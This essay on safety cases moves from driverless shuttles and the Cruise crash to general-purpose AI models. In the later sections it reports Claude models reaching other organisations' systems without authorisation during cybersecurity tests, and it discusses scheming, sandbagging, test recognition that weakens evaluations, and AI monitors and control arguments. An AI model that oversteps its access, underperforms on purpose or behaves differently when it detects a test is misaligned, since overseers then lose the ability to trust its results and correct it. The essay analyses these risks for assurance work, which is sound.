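A company that promises to learn from operation must specify what it will measure, and UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for this purpose. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the engineers have to find out what their argument missed. Ride smoothness is not a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it. A camera's miss rate becomes an indicator only after someone has worked out how high it can be before a safety claim fails.

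The shuttle company's rule of suspending the service after two long misses in the first year is such an indicator, tied to the claim about the detector. Crossing the threshold would not quite prove that claim false, because a detector that meets it can still have two long misses by bad luck. Koopman and Kane allow for this when the claim is about a rate. If the safety case permits one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within the limit, and only the whole fleet's record can show whether incidents are too frequent.

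Injuries are too rare to be a useful indicator with only ten shuttles, and even long misses should occur only about once in three years. The company needs to count more frequent events, such as a shuttle braking late or detecting a person only at the last moment. Koopman and Wagner make near misses central for this reason, and the aviation industry has long investigated them without waiting for a crash.

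Engineers can also use such measurements to update the confidence figures in the argument. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated trial of this on a traffic cone detector. In tests before operation, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which in subjective logic gives a belief of 0.956 in the claim that it performs well enough. The researchers added some uncertainty because they might not know enough about the test data.

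During the simulated drive, software checked ten frames at a time. A frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Ten good frames produce an opinion with a belief of 10/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12, which the method merges with the existing opinion, so confidence grows slowly. If one frame is a violation, the new opinion includes a disbelief of 1/12. The method merges it in the same way, then shifts belief in the claim to disbelief in proportion to that 1/12. When the detector missed several partly hidden cones, belief in the claim dropped at once and took a long time to recover.

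Herd and colleagues chose this asymmetry deliberately and say it departs from Bayesian updating. The resulting figure makes a sensible alarm, but it is no longer a probability, so the company should not put it into the risk bound. The simulation provided the position of every cone, whereas on a real street someone would have to find out what the detector had missed. The method also assumes successive groups of frames are independent, but a shuttle recording ten frames a second that waited beside the same three cones for a minute would collect 60 groups of nearly identical frames.

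### How much evidence survives an update

The strictest rule is in IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, which accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. After any change, the old record no longer counts. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, consider this too harsh, because small changes rarely ruin a system and the old record is still relevant.

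Before deploying a change, an assessor can ask how confident she is that the new situation will be no worse than the old one. For a software fix, she could look at how often similar fixes have made things worse. If one in 20 has, she can claim at most 95% confidence that this one won't. Waymo's August 2025 release, which caused its cars to drive past school buses, would count as an update that made things worse. Adding an independent monitor to an unchanged system justifies more confidence, because the new system should fail only where the old one did, unless the monitor itself causes new failures.

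In one of their examples, a company moves an unchanged car to a new city. The mathematics is the same for new software on the old streets. The company wants 95% confidence that the car causes at most one death per 100 million miles. Beforehand, it is 90% confident, for each city, that the rate is at least a hundred times lower than this limit. If it ignores the evidence from the first city, it needs about 75 million miles without a death in the second. The table, calculated from Salako and colleagues' formula, shows what happens if the company is also 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first.

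| Death-free miles in the first city | Death-free miles still needed in the second |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 5 billion | 62 million |

The clean record from the first city greatly increases confidence in the car's safety in the second, but only up to a point. After that, more good miles in the first city make the car look less safe in the second, which is absurd. This happens because the company has not ruled out that the car is bad in the second city precisely when it is excellent in the first, and a very long clean record makes it almost certain that the car is excellent in the first. An assessor who gets this result should go back and state how she believes the two cities are related.

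The old miles don't help if the company is only 80% confident that the second city is no worse, because its confidence in the comparison has to exceed its 90% confidence in the car. That condition is hard to meet with software that changes every few weeks, which gives a company a reason to change the safety-critical parts less often than the rest. Finding out how past updates turned out may be expensive, and Salako and colleagues suggest using calculations like these to see whether the extra confidence would justify the expense.

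### Cruise in San Francisco

Between August and October 2023, California allowed a driverless taxi company to expand, then restricted it, then took its cars off the road. On 10 August the state's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge fares throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

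On 24 October, the day of Koopman's presentation, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, the company had at first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

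One crash is weak evidence about an injury rate, but it can refute a specific claim, in this case that pulling over after a collision is safe. The software had mistaken the impact for a side collision, and Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions. If that had been the only problem, restricting the cars until the fix was ready might have been enough.

The misleading reports were a better reason to withdraw the whole fleet. Regulators get nearly all their evidence about a robotaxi company from the company itself, including records of mileage and near misses. Once it has left out the worst few seconds of a crash, they have less reason to trust its other records, and a software update can't restore that trust. Three years earlier, Koopman and Wagner had listed a transparent safety culture as a condition for deployment.

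### Who accepts the doubts that remain

Assurance 2.0 requires someone to assess and accept each residual doubt, but a company can easily give that task to whoever happens to be available. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman (2023) ranks who decides, and on what data, as the first ethical issue in deployment.

A reasonable rule is that people may accept doubts on behalf of those they answer to. The shuttle company's board can accept doubt about whether passengers will like the service, since only its shareholders stand to lose. The doubt about the staged encounters concerns people who cross the road, so the town or a national regulator should be the one to accept it, in writing, after an independent assessor has explained it. The engineer who found it should describe it as clearly as she can, but since her employer wants to launch, she should not have to sign it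 off.

The person who approves an AI system may not understand its safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (August 2026) worry that this is becoming more common as companies hurry and AI drafts more of the documents. A polished safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers should have to demonstrate their own understanding.

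Each decision-maker would write a statement claiming to understand well enough the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision, and why this is the right decision to be considering. To support this claim, they would have to reason through the case, explain it in their own words, predict how it would change if something else changed, challenge it, and say how to revise it. They could rely on experts for parts they cannot follow, provided they say so and justify their trust. They would also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. The verdict could be "sufficient", "sufficient subject to reservations" or "insufficient".

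Suppose the shuttles went faster, and one long miss in ten caused a serious injury instead of one in 20. The risk from missed pedestrians would double. A town councillor could be asked to work this out, and anyone who can't probably shouldn't be accepting doubts about the detector.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method for 12 weeks on a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wanted to use an AI coding agent, and a team of four played the safety experts and the decision-maker. They hoped to reuse a Google DeepMind safety case, but it covered only use inside Google. Its threshold for severe harm was also taken to be over $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. The team first narrowed the plan from general use to a coding agent for product developers. In the end, it reviewed only whether to invest in better controls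 and more evidence before considering deployment.

Narrowing the decision was sensible, but an ordinary review might have achieved much of it, because the team had found the problems with DeepMind's case and narrowed the plan before anyone drafted a statement of understanding. Drafting the statements did expose gaps in the team members' understanding of a case they had built themselves. They also devised tests for the decision-maker, but nobody took them, so the trial does not show whether the tests can distinguish people who understand a safety case from those who have merely read it. It also leaves open how far trust can extend when a chief executive relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

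## General-purpose AI models

RobotCorp's coding agent would run on a general-purpose model, which people can use in many ways its developer has not listed. One customer might have the model summarise a contract, while another lets it operate a computer overnight. The shuttle company can leave snow out of its operating domain, but the developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable list of conditions. The developer also has no agreed unit for counting failures, since one request may take a second and another a week. The harms that worry developers most, such as help with making a biological weapon, are far larger than the harm from a crash.

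Most of the notions that apply to the shuttle have a counterpart here, though some of the counterparts are weak.

| Notion | Driverless shuttle | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | One route, in stated weather | Whatever customers ask for, with whatever tools they connect |
| Failure rate | Long misses per person who steps out | No agreed demand to count |
| Acceptance criterion | One serious injury per 10 million miles | Mostly limits on abilities, and words such as "low" |
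| Unlisted conditions | New ones turn up as the shuttles drive | Users also invent new ones on purpose |
| Monitor | A radar that works in glare | Often another language model |
| Assurance argument | Claims, evidence and defeaters | The same |

The size of the possible harm limits what engineers can learn from operation. For a single industrial site, HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need 15,000 years of accident-free operation to support such a limit from the operating record alone. Operators can expand a shuttle fleet in stages because a few injuries would reveal that the service is unsafe. With a general-purpose model, the first sign of a problem could be a catastrophe, so developers have to learn from near misses and from arguments about what the model can do.

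A general-purpose model has no defined domain of use, but a customer can partly supply one by restricting the model's tasks and access. For example, a company that uses a model only to sort invoices, and gives it no internet access, can test it on last year's invoices and limit the damage the model could do. The company would still benefit from a safety case for the model as a component of the company's system. Developers do not currently supply one, as Barrett and colleagues note in their paper on decision-makers' understanding.

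### What a developer can claim

In their study of confidence, Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types of safety argument for these models. An inability argument is that the model cannot cause the harm. A control argument is that the model could cause the harm, but safeguards prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm, but people can trust it not to.

An argument from inability is attractive because a developer can support it by showing that the model fails at test tasks, without having to show what it is inclined to do. The best-known public example comes from Google DeepMind.

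### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. They claimed that the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm in this way. A scheming model, they reasoned, would need stealth comparable to that of the most skilled humans. It would also need situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and how people are using and overseeing it. They then ran tests to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities. If H means that the model can cause severe harm, S that it has the stealth and A that it has the awareness, the argument is

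H ⇒ (S and A)

not S, or not A

therefore not H

The logic is valid, so any doubt has to concern the premises.

Two missing abilities look like a strong position. If DeepMind were 90% sure that each was missing, and the doubts were independent, the chance that the model had both would be only 1%. But a model that deliberately did badly in tests could spoil both sets of results together. If 5 percentage points of each 10% doubt came from that possibility, the combined doubt would be just over 5%. (Such a model would also have the very awareness that the tests had failed to find.)

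*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the argument using Assurance 2.0. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or four person-months in all. They first read the case separately, then checked its logic, sketched the system and the ways it might cause harm, assessed the test results and wrote three countercases. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, DeepMind and the reviewers did not exchange arguments over several rounds.

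The reviewers could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming, because the case did not define "severe harm". Elsewhere, DeepMind had described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left it to society to judge which harms qualify. The reviewers used their own definition, which was a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

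The case also did not describe the system, so "the model" could mean the network alone or the network with tools, long-term memory and filters. DeepMind wrote the case for internal deployment, which might cover a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Gmail. The reviewers could not establish whether anyone had used the case to decide on deployment or it was purely research.

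DeepMind's demand for exceptional stealth rested on the premise that employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counter-examples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million. Neither incident required stealth, because in each case ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change.

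CrowdStrike is the better counter-example, since Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. The premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm at all, so one case is enough to refute it. This holds even if, as DeepMind could answer, both cases were accidents and a rare accident among a great many harmless updates is weak evidence about what someone could do on purpose.

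The reviewers found the test results moderately good evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that the model lacked the tested abilities in deployment. The argument depended on the second claim. The reviewers gave their judgments in words rather than numbers because the probabilities were too subjective and the evidence overlapped.

DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters and called them important, but maintained that its case would hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed DeepMind regarded these defeaters as acceptable residual doubts. But DeepMind had neither estimated the risks nor explained why they were acceptable. A town in the same position would know that the staged encounters might be unrealistic, but not how much that could matter.

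Even a sound inability argument eventually stops being valid, because it relies on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers keep improving to make their products more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to specify what observation would make it no longer valid, much as the shuttle company decided beforehand to suspend its service after two long misses.

Bloomfield helped to invent Assurance 2.0, and a case written without that method in mind was bound to break some of its rules. But the criticisms that the case didn't define harm or describe the system would apply under any method. The reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument, and considered its gaps typical of the field.

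### What a passed test is worth

When the shuttle's detector does badly in a test, the company has to improve it, so a badly run test will often cost the company money. An inability argument reverses this incentive. The developer hopes the model will do badly, and a careless test can make the model look safer than it is.

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. Better instructions, tools or a longer memory can turn failure into success. Some models can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used its model Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. The teams reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's abilities,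 so teams with better tools might have got further.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that oversight depends on are weakening. In its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). UK AISI counted every case in which the model considered the possibility, while Anthropic counted only the audit transcripts in which signals inside the network linked the recognition to a choice the model made.

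Recognition weakens a test only if the model behaves differently because of it. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of real situations of some kind, and testers stage 100 of them. If the model recognises a share r of the tests and behaves well in all of those, its chance of passing all 100 is

(1 − 0.05 × (1 − r))¹⁰⁰

| Share of tests the model recognises | Chance that it passes all 100 | How many times likelier a model that never misbehaves is to pass |
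|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 170 |
| 43% | 5.5% | 18 |
| 96% | 82% | 1.2 |

At 96%, the hundred clean results would in the worst case be nearly worthless, though a model can suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would in real use. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Without one, readers cannot tell how much to discount the results.

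Outside evaluators have begun to give less weight to tests that tempt a model to misbehave. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models, assessed a claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals. METR rated its agreement "Uncertain" and noted that artificial temptations are less informative when a model can recognise them. Apollo Research (2026), another evaluator, wants access to models' internals so that it can look for signs that a model recognises a test without saying so. This would help, though those internal signals also need interpretation.

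These problems affect more than one company. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have safety frameworks, and IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes tests before deployment as the core empirical method for judging a frontier model's safety. Monitoring during use can catch some of what the tests miss. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) notes that developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another. As with the shuttle's two cameras, this helps less if both models fail in the same situations.

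### Rare behaviour on a large scale

If a model does something seriously harmful once in 10 million requests, a test with 10,000 requests has a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A service that handles 100 million requests a day would produce the same failure about ten times daily. Counting failures in a test of that size cannot establish that the failure is so rare, because 10,000 clean answers show only that the rate is probably below about 1 in 3,300.

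In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a way to forecast rare behaviour from a small sample of prompts. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so engineers can calculate how likely a given harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear. They do this for each prompt in the sample, then measure how the highest probability rises as the sample grows. In the invented example below, the number of zeros in that probability halves each time the sample grows tenfold. Engineers measure the first three rows and forecast the last two.

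| Prompts | Highest probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 32 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 6 |

If the pattern holds, a million requests would produce one or two harmful answers, but 10,000 test requests would probably produce none. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict undesirable behaviour across up to a thousandfold increase in prompts, such as from 1,000 to a million.

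The forecast assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the sample. This assumption is less reliable than it was for the shuttle, because some users deliberately search for prompts that make a model misbehave, whereas pedestrians do not look for clothes that the detector fails to recognise. The method is also harder to apply to an agent that works for hours, because engineers have to specify the harmful behaviour they are looking for, and it may take many forms.

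When Anthropic searched for a rare behaviour in its models, the number of incidents it found depended on which transcripts it included. In 2026, it discovered that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, because it overlooked some transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe.

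Three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000, whereas four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The first rate is far more relevant to the hazard, which arises when a model believes it is in a simulation but can reach real systems. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably don't involve that situation. Even 1 in 47,000 is only a rough guide, because all four incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner and may share a cause.

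The large scan found all four known incidents again. This is a useful check on the search, but a search that finds only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

### Risk reports and thresholds

Developers have started to publish their own estimates of residual risk. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July and raises the rating for misalignment to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. Doubt about an argument raised the stated risk, as it did the bound on the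 shuttle's injury rate.

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the August report, explains how Anthropic reaches its rating. Anthropic separates misalignment it has observed from severe misalignment it may have missed, and divides the latter into pervasive misalignment, which appears across a wide range of inputs, and misalignment confined to particular contexts. It then considers how likely each kind is, how much harm it could do and whether safeguards would prevent that harm. Most of the ratings are in words, which makes them hard to combine. Anthropic considers unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks it only "somewhat likely" that it could mitigate the resulting harm. If the first phrase means 1% and the second leaves a 30% chance of failure, the product is 3 in 1,000. If "very unlikely" instead means 1 in 10,000, the product is 3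 in 100,000.

Much of the reasoning depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. If this is true, Anthropic would probably have noticed severe misalignment, so not having noticed any is good evidence against it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find misalignment. Several other claims also lose their support if the models do have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists among its limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. The commentary finds many of the arguments "hand-wavy", though it welcomes the attempt to formalise the risk.

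A control argument can fail when part of a safeguard is missing, even if the safeguard did well in tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that help guard against chemical and biological misuse. It had not noticed the gap earlier.

Developers' thresholds mostly concern what a model can do, whereas the shuttle's acceptance criterion limits harm. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards or closer scrutiny. The table gives three of Anthropic's thresholds, with the company's judgements from the September card and from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

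| Threshold | What counts as crossing it | Anthropic's judgement in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | The model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon | Crossed |
| CB-2 | The model could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons | Not crossed |
| AI research | AI causes a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development | Not crossed |

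Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. The reviewers of its Gemini case point out that these categories leave out combinations, such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming.

Mowshowitz objects that judgements about thresholds rest on impressions. In the exercise with Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not reached CB-2 but asks what higher number would have changed that conclusion. The shuttle company set its target of 6,000 encounters before the test, so it can answer that question.

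The threshold for AI research is numerical, and it has caused more disagreement. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". By November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and potentially as much as 3 times.

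A best estimate of 1.9 is below a threshold of 2, but if the range extends to 3, the true figure could well be above it. Anthropic's stated reason for Opus 5.5 is that its internal measures do not show a sustained doubling. The shuttle company, by contrast, has to show that its rate is below the limit. An early-warning threshold should probably follow the shuttle company's rule, because a warning given only after the threshold has been shown to be crossed comes late.

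Outside reviewers depend on the developer for access. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, drew on an unredacted report and found its evidence generally clear. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the company's internal report alone for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It redacted nothing, and their conclusions did not change. For the November review, METR saw extensive non-public data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything. The November terms are much better, because a veto leaves readers unable to tell whether a more critical review exists.

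### Useful discipline or false precision

The review of DeepMind's case is the best evidence that engineering practice carries over to general-purpose models. The reviewers asked what the system was, where it would run and how severe a harm had to be to count, which are questions any railway engineer would ask. They had no special access to the company, yet they found serious gaps in a case written by capable people.

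The numbers transfer less well to general-purpose models. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much rigour a given level of risk requires, but Barrett and colleagues point out that developers of frontier models have no such standard. Their calculation that seven components would each need 99.3% confidence covered only a fragment of one safety case. In the Gemini review, the two people who weighed the evidence found the exercise valuable but its outputs not directly useful. A published figure of one catastrophe in 10 million years would seem as credible as an aviation figure without comparable operating experience to support it.

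Without numbers, nobody can compare a "low" risk with a limit, and a developer can change its rating from "very low" to "low" without anyone knowing whether the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold. Barrett and colleagues suggest stating a maximum probability that harm will exceed a given sum of money or number of lives. That probability may be little better than a guess, but to state it the developer must at least define the harm, which DeepMind's case did not do.

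A sensible compromise is to use numbers for things that can be counted or measured, such as the share of tests a model recognises as tests or the hours it takes to detect an incident. For the chance of a catastrophe, giving a rough range with reasons is more honest than giving a single figure. Developers should also state in advance which result would change their minds.

Engineering practice also takes more time than developers allow. The Gemini review took three months. Anthropic published a system card for one model on 1 September 2026, for another on 22 September, and for a third by 11 November. A three-month review of the first model, started on its release day, would have ended after both successors were out. A company that uses the model only to sort invoices could keep the reviewed version, just as the shuttle company can freeze its detector.
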